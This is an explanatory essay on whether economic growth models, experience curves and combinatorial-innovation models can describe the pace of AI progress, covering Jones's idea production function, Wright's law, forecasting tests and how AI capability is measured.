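# Can models of endogenous technological growth describe the pace and direction of AI progress?

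## What does it mean for technological growth to be endogenous?

Endogenous growth theory explains technological progress by causes inside the economy, such as how many people do research, what they can earn from it, and whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The pace of technology is therefore a result of the model, rather than an assumption as it is in an exogenous model. Economists developed most endogenous growth models in the 1980s and 1990s to explain why living standards in rich countries keep rising. Researchers now also use them to study artificial intelligence, a technology that can do some of the research that improves it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of AI progress on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

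### Where technology comes from

The usual starting point is Robert Solow's 1956 model, in which output depends on labour, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and the level of technology. Capital has diminishing returns. A worker's first computer helps a lot but the fifth hardly helps at all, so adding capital cannot keep output per person growing forever. Lasting growth has to come from technology, which the model assumes improves at a constant rate whatever anyone does. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of what AI would do to the standard growth models, notes that an exogenous model takes this growth as given without explaining its causes. That does little harm as long as technology grows at a steady rate, but the model can't be used to predict what would happen if twice as many people did research, or if machines began to do it.

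*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) explains technological growth as the result of research done for profit. Trained people can work either in production or in research. Researchers design new goods, and firms buy the patents on those designs because a patent lets its owner charge more for the good than it costs to make. Changes in patent law or taxes change how many people go into research, and therefore how fast the whole economy grows.

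Romer's model rests on the claim that ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Most goods are *rival*. If one person is using a machine, or an hour of a doctor's time, nobody else can use it. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. The firm can double its output by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, without needing a second design. If it had also put 20,000 hours into the design and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage, so doubling every input, including engineering time, would more than double output.

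Economists call this increasing returns. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making it, the firm would have no money to pay for the design, so firms need patents, secrecy, or some other way to keep rivals out for a while. The benefit for growth outweighs this problem. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a survey of Romer's work, compares a new computer, which makes one worker more productive, with the code for the first spreadsheet, which could make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the stock per person.

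In Romer's model new goods join the old ones and never make them obsolete, which Romer admitted was unrealistic. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model in which each innovation is a better or cheaper version of an existing product and takes over its market. An innovator earns profits only until the next innovation displaces theirs. Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 economics prize for this theory of creative destruction (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025). AI companies supersede one another's models in a similar way. Like Romer's theory, though, Aghion and Howitt's attributes the speed of growth to people doing research for profit and finding nonrival ideas.

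### The idea production function

Any such theory needs a rule for how research turns into technology. The rule in general use goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who modified Romer's. In its common form it reads:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time. In work on AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
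- **R** is research effort. In the economics of the 1990s this meant researchers. For AI it covers people, the computing they use for experiments, and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues combine the growth rates of these inputs by weighting each with its share of spending.
- **δ** is a constant that sets the general productivity of research and absorbs the choice of units.
- **λ** measures how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, twice the effort yields twice the discoveries. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times the effort to double them, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A value above 1 would mean that they make one another more productive.
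- **β** measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

β is the letter that decides most of what follows, and it nets out opposing forces. Earlier discoveries are tools for making later ones. But researchers also tend to pick the easy discoveries first, and newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. If β lies between 0 and 1, the tools win in absolute terms: a more advanced technology gains more per year from the same effort, but not proportionally more. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. What matters for growth is the percentage gain, so it helps to divide both sides by A:

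growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If research effort R stays the same every year, and A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year, the sign of β determines how A grows after that.

| | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after 5 years | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| A after 9 years | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Growth rate in year 9 | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| A after 30 years | 4 | 20 | no value |

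When β is above zero, technology keeps improving, but by ever smaller percentages. When β is zero, growth is exponential. When β is below zero, the percentage growth rate rises as technology improves, and growth is hyperbolic. In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes five years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the intervals sum to ten years and the equation gives infinity at year ten. Trammell and Korinek use the same arithmetic to explain what growth economists mean by infinite output in finite time. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve implies that something outside the equation will intervene before that date.

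Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for a growth rate that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed. In this simple model, this happens when β < 0. They do not assume constant exponents, and they point out that a technology could meet the condition for a while, speed up, and then stop meeting it.

### Why Romer's version failed

Romer's equation sets λ = 1 and β = 0, the knife-edge case between growth that fades and growth that explodes. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended the choice partly as convenient and partly by arguing that recent history gave no evidence of research opportunities running out.

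Jones supplied the evidence five years later. If β is zero, the growth rate should rise in step with research effort, but research effort in industrial countries had grown exponentially for decades without productivity growth speeding up. In later work with Nicholas Bloom and others, Jones found the same pattern in semiconductors, farming, medicine and individual firms. Their typical estimate is that research productivity, the growth rate per unit of research effort, falls by about 5 per cent a year. Jones puts β at roughly 1/4 for semiconductors, 1 for firms and 3 for the economy as a whole. Romer's prediction does rather well only over the very long run, as growth rates rose with the world's population over thousands of years.

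If β is positive, how has growth stayed steady for so long? Because effort has grown too. The growth rate of A stays constant only if R^λ and A^β rise at the same pace, so that one cancels the other. Write g_R for the growth rate of research effort and g_A for that of technology. R^λ then grows at the rate λ·g_R, and A^β at the rate β·g_A. Setting them equal gives

g_A = λ · g_R / β

If λ = 1 and β = 3, the figure for the whole economy, research effort that grows by 6 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 2 per cent a year. With the semiconductor figure of β = 1/4, research effort that grows by 9 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 36 per cent a year. That is a doubling about every two years, close to Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. In this equation, most of the difference between the two growth rates comes from how fast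 ideas get harder to find.

If research effort in the 2 per cent economy stopped growing and stayed at its current level, technological growth would slow gradually, falling to 1 per cent after about 17 years and half a per cent after 50. If research effort instead doubled overnight and then went back to growing at 6 per cent, technological growth would jump to 4 per cent and gradually return to 2, leaving technology about 26 per cent more advanced than it would otherwise have been. In Romer's model, doubling research effort would raise the growth rate permanently.

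Economists call Jones's model *semi*-endogenous because research produces all the technology in it, but long-run growth still depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The long-run growth rate depends only on λ, β and how fast research effort can grow, and in an ordinary economy research effort cannot outgrow the population indefinitely. Jones states this dependence on population growth in the 1995 abstract, and acknowledges in the 2019 survey that economists are still debating the result. Some followers of Aghion and Howitt explain the same data differently. They argue that as an economy grows, its researchers spread across more products, so effort per product stays roughly constant, and so does the growth rate.

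The model's assumption that growth depends on population is the part most likely to fail for AI. The computing power used for experiments can grow far faster than any population, and AI systems can add to research effort directly.

### The returns to research

The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the examples above, r is 1/3 for the whole economy and 4 for semiconductors.

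We can estimate r without estimating λ and β separately. Rearranging the formula for steady growth gives r = g_A / g_R, so we only need the growth rates of technology and research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure the returns to AI research this way. But the ratio equals r exactly only when growth is steady. If research effort has recently begun to grow much faster, technology's growth rate will not yet have caught up, and the ratio will be too low.

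Suppose that AI does all the research and that effective research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology, A. A doubling of technology then doubles research effort. If that extra effort eventually yields more than one further doubling of technology (r > 1), progress accelerates without outside help, and if it yields less than one (r < 1), progress slows down. Whether r for AI research is above or below 1, and whether it stays there, has to be measured.

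### Progress without a planner

A second way to explain technological growth from within comes less from economics than from the study of complex systems. It starts with many people who each try small changes to something that already exists, or combine two existing things. They keep what works and drop the rest, and nobody directs the overall process.

This can lead to *self-organisation*, an orderly pattern in the whole that arises from many local interactions and that no one designed. The people involved still act with intentions. One engineer tries a new setting for training a language model on a small test run because she wants that run to go better. Another reads about the result and combines it with a trick from somewhere else. If the cost of training then falls along a smooth curve for ten years, we need to explain that curve even though neither engineer planned it.

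Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model of "learning by doing" came close to this view. In it, firms get better at production by producing, and knowledge builds up as a side effect. Romer objected that the model did not allow for firms that invest in research on purpose. A more important objection here is that the model did not explain the fixed proportion it assumed between production and knowledge. Complexity theorists have tried to explain such relationships, including the experience curve, a regular fall in cost as cumulative production grows.

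They also give recombination a much larger role. The economist Charles Jones notes in his annotated list, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, that new ideas are often combinations of old ones, but that this insight is "largely absent from state-of-the-art models" of growth. The idea production function represents the whole stock of technology as a single number, A, so two economies can have the same A even if only one has inventions that work well together.

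The two traditions therefore take different things for granted. Growth economists take λ and β as given, or estimate them from data, and try to explain how much research people do and how fast technology advances as a result. Complexity theorists take the supply of trials as given, along with some rule for how a trial succeeds or how parts combine, and try to explain why the returns have the shape they do. A model of blind trial and error can't be used to predict what happens when investors double their funding. Growth economists, for their part, have no good reason to expect β to stay constant. Jones says so directly, and compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins may alternate with poor ones and the diamonds may eventually run out. This is a serious problem for forecasts of AI progress, which usually assume that a past value of β will hold beyond the range in which it was measured.

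### What to measure in AI

All of this needs a number to stand for A. Three are in common use for AI, and they measure different things.

**Algorithmic efficiency** is the measure closest to A in the equation. The gain in A is the amount of computing needed to train a system to a given level of performance in one year, divided by the amount needed to reach the same level in a later year. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026.

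The measure deliberately leaves out what companies gain by using more computing. Accuracy at predicting text is also only a rough guide to what a system can do for its users. The measured rate of improvement depends on scale, which a single value of A doesn't capture. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others in which efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved 1.5-fold a year for small systems and 2.5-fold a year for those at the frontier. Finally, the measure doesn't work for an ability that no earlier system had, because there is no earlier cost to compare.

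**The Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) measures what AI systems can do, regardless of the resources used to build them. The research group Epoch AI takes the scores of many systems on many benchmarks and fits a statistical model in which each system has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. This puts systems on one scale even if they never took the same tests. The index covers only what the benchmarks test, and it gives a single number even to a system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at planning. Its zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so differences in points are meaningful but percentage changes are not. Using the ECI in a growth equation therefore requires first deciding how many points count as a doubling.

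The **time horizon**, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. The result is in minutes or hours, so it is easy to grasp and has a true zero. But the tasks are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, unlike much real work, and a success rate of one half is too low for many uses. Length is also only a proxy for difficulty, so going from one hour to two may be a bigger or smaller step than going from ten hours to twenty. Cunningham and colleagues describe both the ECI and the time horizon as common but flawed measures of capability.

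The ECI and the time horizon also combine two causes that the equation separates, since a system can score higher because its developers found better algorithms or because they spent more on training it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model capability as a separate quantity that depends on both algorithmic efficiency and training compute.

The value of r also depends on how technology is measured. If one analyst measures it by A and another by the square of A, every doubling on the first scale is two doublings on the second, so the second analyst will find a value of r twice as high from the same history. Both will find the same sign for β and reach the same conclusion about whether growth fades or explodes when research effort is fixed. But the rule that r must exceed 1 for AI to speed up its own development holds only on a scale where doubling the technology also doubles the research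 effort that AI supplies.

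## How can steady improvement arise from trial and error?

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published evidence that airframes get cheaper to build as a factory builds more of them. The fall followed a rule: each time cumulative output doubled, cost fell by roughly the same percentage. Engineers and economists have since reported the same pattern for many other products, and they call it Wright's law or the experience curve. In symbols, the cost c of the y-th unit is

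c(y) = c(1) · y^(−α)

where α sets the speed of improvement. Each doubling of output multiplies cost by 2^(−α), a number known as the progress ratio. A typical value is 0.8, according to McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, which means an α of about 0.32. If the 100th aircraft costs $100,000, the 200th costs $80,000, the 400th $64,000 and the 800th $51,200. Each doubling cuts cost by a fifth, but takes twice as many aircraft as the doubling before, so a factory with constant output improves ever more slowly.

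*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* points out that Wright's hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far. This makes little difference in the long run, because if the average follows a power law, the cost of the latest unit soon follows one with the same exponent. Wright also had no settled view of the cause. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that he deliberately avoided calling the result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it. For decades, it remained unclear why cost should follow a power law rather than some other falling curve.

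### One component

John Muth showed in 1986 that blind search is enough to produce the law. In a simple example, a technology has a single component whose cost starts at 1. Each attempt to improve it produces a random design whose cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The engineers adopt the new design only if it is cheaper than the current one.

If the current cost is c, the chance that an attempt succeeds is also c, and a success halves the cost on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c × c/2, or c²/2. Whenever the cost halves, the wait for the next success doubles, so each halving takes twice as many attempts as the one before. Cost therefore falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. The exact average is 1/(1 + t). Calculating from the expected saving alone gives twice that at late times, because it ignores variation between runs, but it also gives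 a 1/t decline. In a thousand attempts, only seven or eight succeed on average, and cost falls to about a thousandth of its starting value.

Cheap designs may be rarer than in the example above. McNerney and colleagues assume that the chance of beating a cost c is proportional to c^γ, where γ measures how hard the component is to improve. The example has γ = 1. With γ = 2, only about one attempt in 100 beats a cost of 0.1, and cost falls as 1/√t.

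### Components that depend on one another

With γ = 1, Muth's model gives a progress ratio of 50 per cent, which implies far faster improvement than most real products show. One possible reason is that the parts of a real product affect one another. Philip Auerswald, Stuart Kauffman and two co-authors included such interactions in a model in 2000. It treated a production process as a recipe with many steps, in which changing one step also changes the cost of others. Their simulations sometimes produced curves that looked like power laws, but the model had six parameters and gave no formula for the exponent.

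McNerney and colleagues simplified the model until they could derive one. Their technology has n components, each with its own cost. A component could be the step "move a box across a room", which a forklift does until someone replaces it with a conveyor belt. A table that engineers call a design structure matrix records which components affect which others. Each attempt at innovation then has four steps:

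1. Pick a component at random.
2. Use the matrix to find every component whose cost depends on it, including the component itself. In the simplest version there are always d of these, and d is the connectivity of the design.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of the d components.
4. Add up the new costs. If the sum is lower than the old sum for the same components, keep all the new costs. If not, reject them all.

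The all-or-nothing rule in step 4 is what slows things down. Take γ = 1 and a group of components that together cost 0.1. If the group has one member, a random draw beats 0.1 one time in 10. With two members, both draws have to come out low together, and the chance is one in 200. With three it is one in 6,000. In general the cost falls at a rate proportional to c^(γd+1), which leads in the long run to

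c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)), so that α = 1/(γd)

The exponent is one divided by difficulty times connectivity.

| Difficulty × connectivity (γd) | Exponent α | Progress ratio | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% | 8-fold |
| 6 | 0.17 | 89% | 64-fold |

The exponent does not depend on the number of components, n. A larger n only lengthens the early period before the power law sets in, so in the long run a design with a thousand components can improve as fast as one with ten, if each component affects the same small number of others in both designs.

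The formula may also explain where β in the idea production function comes from. If the level of technology A is 1/c, and research effort R is the number of attempts per year, then McNerney's equation is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = γd. The returns to research, r, equal α. Since γ and d are both positive, β is too, so with constant effort, the percentage gains from blind search through a fixed design always shrink. Jones's β of about 3 for the whole economy would fit a design of average difficulty (γ = 1) in which each part affects two others. The β of 1/4 for semiconductors would need a γ of 1/4 or less, meaning that good designs are far more common than in Muth's uniform draw. This comparison is loose because nobody measured the two sides in the same units, but it gives β a meaning that one could check against an engineering drawing.

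This prediction is hard to check because, although engineers can count the connections in a design, McNerney and colleagues admit that γ is hard to measure separately. They propose comparing many technologies in the hope that differences in γ average out, in which case the more connected designs should have improved more slowly. The empirical study *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* supports this pattern in a comparison of whole technological domains, such as batteries and flywheels. The model also leaves out nearly everything an engineer knows. Every draw ignores the current design and all earlier failures, and the matrix never changes, although real engineers often make progress by redrawing the connections. McNerney and colleagues expect an intelligent designer to do better than their model.

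### Bottlenecks and staircases

In most real designs, some components affect many others and some affect almost none. A component can get cheaper when engineers pick it directly or when they pick another component that affects it. Its long-run rate of improvement depends on the easiest of these routes, which is the one that requires the fewest components to change together. The component whose easiest route requires the most components to change together improves most slowly, and eventually it determines how fast the whole technology improves.

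Suppose that γ = 1, one component needs four simultaneous changes, and the rest need two. Ignoring constants, the cost of the slow component falls as t^(−1/4) and that of the others as t^(−1/2). After 10,000 attempts, the slow component has fallen to 0.1 and the others to 0.01. After 100 million attempts, the slow component has fallen to 0.01 and the others to 0.0001. The slow component now makes up almost all of the remaining cost, so further work on the others barely reduces the total.

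McNerney and colleagues simulated designs of this kind with seven components, 50,000 times each. When four components tied for slowest, the total cost fell fairly smoothly, because the four improved at different times and the steps averaged out. When a single component was slowest, the cost fell in distinct steps. It barely changed for long stretches because attempts to improve that component rarely succeeded. When one did, it cut the largest item in the total by a big fraction, and the cost of the whole technology dropped at once. For a while after such a drop, the next-slowest component mattered again, and progress was faster than its long-run rate. The pattern was somewhere in between for a design with two slow components.

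Two runs of the same uneven design could differ widely through luck alone, even with constant effort and the same rule for success. So an observer who sees a long pause followed by a large step can't conclude that the search has changed. The cost of the whole technology falls in steps because one part dominates it.

Suppose an AI engineer can try a new schedule for the learning rate, the size of the steps in which a neural network adjusts during training, without changing the rest of the system. A new architecture, however, might need different optimiser settings, a different memory layout and new code for the chips, and it could look worse than the old one until all of these are right. If the architecture were the bottleneck, the model would predict long stretches of small gains elsewhere, which matter less and less, and an occasional large improvement. In this model, reducing the connections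 between parts makes progress both faster and smoother, because people can improve each part separately.

### How well the curves forecast

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested the forecasts of six proposed laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in the records, it fitted the laws to the earlier data only and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened next. Besides Wright's law, the six included a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year whatever anyone does, and Goddard's law, in which cost depends only on the current year's output, through economies of scale. The others were combinations or variants of these.

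Wright's law made the best forecasts, but they were only slightly better than those of Moore's law, and Goddard's law was not much worse except at short range. Forecast errors differed about a tenth as much between laws as between technologies. William Nordhaus's law, which combines Wright's and Moore's, fitted past data well, but Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison because its forecasts were so erratic.

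That it is possible to forecast at all from so little information is perhaps the more surprising result. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift: each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. In the usual method of fitting a straight line, a bad year is a temporary departure from the trend. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and the forecast starts from the latest cost. If we estimate the drift from m yearly changes and forecast h years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the squared size of a typical yearly shock, is approximately

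h + h²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. A further correction, for not knowing the size of a typical shock, matters when m is small. With m = 5 and a 20-year forecast, the sum is 20 + 80 = 100, so the typical error is ten times a typical yearly shock, mostly because the record is too short.

Farmer and Lafond compared this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The real errors were larger because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. When they used a single number to account for this, and chose its value to match the errors, the formula gave about the right error at every horizon up to 20 years. Their forecast for solar panels started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. The published figures imply a central forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents, with a 95 per cent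 range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. The price was therefore likely to fall, with only a 5 per cent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013, but the size of the fall was very uncertain.

Technologies that improve faster are harder to forecast. In the same data, the typical yearly shock, measured in logarithms, is about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Milk production improved slowly and steadily, while DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, had shocks about as large as its average yearly gain.

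These tests probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies because the data showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of a technology's life doesn't know whether it will improve. The main studies also share authors and much of one database, so they are not independent confirmations of one another. The forecasts may also err in either direction. Farmer and Lafond found that progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast, while *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and models predicted slower cost falls than occurred.

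The slope can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, reports that cost has followed Wright's law closely but that the curve has been steeper since about 2010. Extrapolating from the earlier data would have predicted more expensive launches than we have now.

### Is it really learning?

Wright's and Moore's laws forecast costs almost equally well, although costs fall because of production in Wright's law and because of the passage of time in Moore's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared their forecasts across 51 products. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used actual future production.

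Devendra Sahal had explained why in 1979. If output grows exponentially, so does cumulative output, and the two laws become the same curve. In Lafond and colleagues' data on solar panels, cumulative production grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 32 per cent a year while cost fell by about 12 per cent a year. Dividing 12 by 32 gives 0.38, the Wright exponent they measure directly. Cumulative output is also a sum over many years, so it smooths out the fluctuations in production that might have helped researchers tell the two laws apart.

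Nordhaus turned this into an objection in a 2009 paper on the perils of the learning model. When output grows exponentially, no regression can separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway. For solar, the yearly percentage fall in cost is 12 = b × 32 + x, where 32 is the percentage growth of output, b is the true effect of experience and x is the outside progress. Three pairs of values fit the data equally well: b = 0.38 with x = 0, b = 0.19 with x = 6, and b = 0 with x = 12. If a subsidy doubled the growth of output, costs would fall by 24 per cent a year in the first case, 18 in the second and still 12 in the third.

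Causation may also run from cost to output, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper for any reason. Thompson ran simulations in which experience had no effect on cost, and the usual regression still produced an apparent effect. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee on real technologies that improved substantially before anyone had made them in commercial quantities.

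Answering Nordhaus requires a period in which output did not grow exponentially and did not depend on price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American arms production during the Second World War, when the army ordered what the front needed, more or less regardless of cost, and output rose sharply, levelled off and fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had dropped steeply by the following spring. The labour used per car kept falling even as output shrank, in line with *cumulative* production. Experience and a general time trend each accounted for about half of the fall in costs across the paper's data, which included 152 monthly records of labour productivity, cost data for more than 500 products, and price indices for ten categories.

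The wartime data are the best available evidence that the experience curve is partly causal, and that treating it as entirely causal overstates the effect of experience by roughly a factor of two. But the estimate that half of the curve is causal is an average over very different products. An earlier study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped rising when output was cut back. "Experience" here also covers anything that grows along with production, including research, so we can't tell from the wartime data how much of the effect comes from workers learning on the job. A mobilised economy with almost unlimited demand may also be a poor guide to ordinary industries.

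### What would count as experience in AI?

Applying these ideas to AI requires a substitute for cumulative production. Copies of a trained model cost almost nothing to make, so counting them as Wright counted aircraft would be pointless. In the trial-and-error models, progress depends on the number of attempts at improvement, and production is only a proxy for that number. McNerney and colleagues list cumulative investment, installed capacity, research spending and time as other possible proxies.

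For AI, the nearest equivalent of an attempt is an experiment, such as a training run that tests one change. Outsiders can't count these, so they would have to estimate the number from the computing power or money that developers have spent on experiments so far. That works only if each experiment requires about the same amount. Some changes help small models but not large ones, so developers have to test at close to full scale, and full scale keeps growing. If the budget for experiments grows fourfold and each useful test needs four times as much, the number of attempts stays the same. Customer use is another possible measure of attempts, since developers learn from it, but most of the search takes place before release.

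The estimate of r depends largely on how we measure research input. Suppose, for illustration, that training becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year. If we measure input by the number of experiments, and that number doubles yearly, r is 1.3. If we measure it by spending, and spending quadruples yearly, r is 0.66. AI that does its own research would speed up if r were above 1, which is true of the first estimate but not the second.

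Nordhaus's problem is also severe in AI, because spending, computing power, research staff and performance have all grown roughly exponentially over the same years. Cunningham and colleagues measure r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. This is the same arithmetic as Sahal's, and it attributes to research effort any progress that would have happened anyway. A sharp slowdown in the growth of computing power, with research staff unchanged, would be the closest equivalent to the wartime experiment.

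The tests described here use data on computer hardware, chemicals, energy and food, so their results apply to AI only by analogy. That may change, because INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond work, has started a programme to collect data on how quickly AI capabilities improve and how fast AI tools spread. Even with a good curve for AI, predicting progress would require a forecast of future effort, and such forecasts are uncertain even for much older technologies. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90 per cent range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for solar power in 2050.

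Moore's law requires no such forecast, and we can use it to roughly estimate the uncertainty. The cost of training a model to GPT-2's accuracy fell roughly 2.5-fold a year in the seven years to 2026. Continuing at that rate gives a central forecast of a further fall of about 100-fold over the next five years. If AI had shocks of the size that Farmer and Lafond's data suggest for a technology improving at that rate, there would be a two-in-three chance of a fall between about 12-fold and 800-fold. Allowing for shocks that carry over from year to year would widen this range.

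## Can combining existing technologies make progress accelerate without limit?

In the trial-and-error models of the last section, the list of components never grows, and each success makes the next one harder to find. Other models treat every invention as a combination of earlier ones. Each new invention then becomes a component for later ones, which can make the next invention easier to find. If that effect is strong enough, β is negative and growth is hyperbolic.

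### Building blocks

The economist Brian Arthur and the biologist Stuart Kauffman are prominent advocates of this view. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) illustrates it with radio. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a type of vacuum tube, with existing parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier let them build an oscillator, which generates pure sine waves, and the two together let them build a mixer, which shifts the frequency of a signal. Adding other standard parts gave them transmitters and receivers, and then broadcasting.

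Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for the set of things that people could make next, given what already exists. Each invention enlarges this set, and Kauffman argues that nobody can list its contents in advance. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) adds that, besides combining existing technologies, people occasionally harness a newly discovered natural phenomenon, which gives them a new kind of building block.

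Arthur and Polak tested the idea in a computer simulation. Its technologies are logic circuits, which turn one set of ones and zeros into another. The simulation starts with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. It also has a list of needs, such as adding two 4-bit numbers, and each need specifies the correct output for every possible input. At each step the program does the following:

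1. Pick between 2 and 12 components at random and wire them together at random.
2. Compare the result with the best existing circuit for each need.
3. Keep the new circuit if it gets more of the outputs right, or does the same job with fewer parts. It then replaces the old circuit and becomes a component for later steps.

In 250,000 steps, the program produced circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder. With a shorter list of needs, chosen to lead up to addition, it produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. An 8-bit adder is one of more than 10^177,554 functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so a program that kept only a finished adder would have had practically no chance of finding one.

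The program succeeded because it kept useful intermediate results. One circuit got only two of the three output bits of a 2-bit addition right. This was better than anything before it, so the program kept it, and a later circuit added the parts that corrected the third bit. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, which adds two bits and a carry, from the list of needs, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It also did worse when they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size.

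Even with a large adjacent possible, complex inventions therefore emerge only if the simpler inventions that lead to them have uses of their own. Arthur and Polak supplied those uses themselves, knowing which circuits they hoped to get. In a real economy, an intermediate invention has to be worth making before anyone knows what it will lead to.

### Counting every combination

Kauffman and several co-authors have turned the theory of the adjacent possible into an equation, known by its initials as the TAP equation. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it in a form equivalent to

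M(t+1) = (1 − μ) · M(t) + Σ s(i) · C(M(t), i), summed over i = 2, 3, …, M(t)

- **M(t)** is the number of different things that exist at step t.
- **μ** is the share of them that goes out of use at each step.
- **C(M, i)** is the number of ways to choose i things out of M.
- **s(i)** is the fraction of those choices that yields something new at each step. It usually falls as i rises, because it's harder to make many things work together.

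Four things can form six pairs, four triples and one set of all four, which makes 11 combinations. Five things can form 26, and ten can form 1,013. Each additional thing roughly doubles the number, because it can join any existing combination.

Suppose M starts at 2, nothing goes out of use, and 1 per cent of all combinations yield something new at each step. M is then an average, so it need not be a whole number.

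| Step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 82 | 83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 26 | about 700,000 |

M grows by less than 1 per cent a step for the first 40 steps, but at step 84 it has more than 200,000 digits. Making larger combinations harder only delays this explosion. If 1 per cent of pairs still succeed, but each further ingredient makes success 100 times rarer, the slow growth lasts about 60 steps longer.

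Losses don't produce steady growth either. In the example above, a loss rate of 0.1 per cent a step delays the explosion by nine steps. A rate above 0.5 per cent leads to extinction, but even a rate of 0.4999 per cent delays the explosion by only about 600 steps. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) proved in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* that a random version of the process always ends in explosion or extinction. In one of their examples, without losses, the explosion comes after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. Someone could therefore predict its date quite well from the parameters, but not from the plateau alone.

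Cortês and colleagues also model people improving a single thing without combining it with anything else. M then grows exponentially, rather than staying on a flat plateau, until combination becomes the main source of growth. The exponential part of the curve shows essentially no sign of the coming change.

Steel and colleagues see the same shape in history. They estimate that there were perhaps a dozen kinds of tool 2.6 million years ago, thousands by 5,000 years ago, and billions today. This is weak evidence for the equation, because many other equations produce a long plateau and a late rise, and the number of potential inventors also grew enormously over that time.

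The equation also assumes that people try every combination at every step. They would have to try about 70 million combinations at step 82 in the table and about 2^700,000 at step 83. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations people can generate and test, but leave it for future work.

### The cost of testing

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, had already built a growth model around that limit. He compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. In his model, potential ideas are abundant, and growth depends on how many of them people can make usable.

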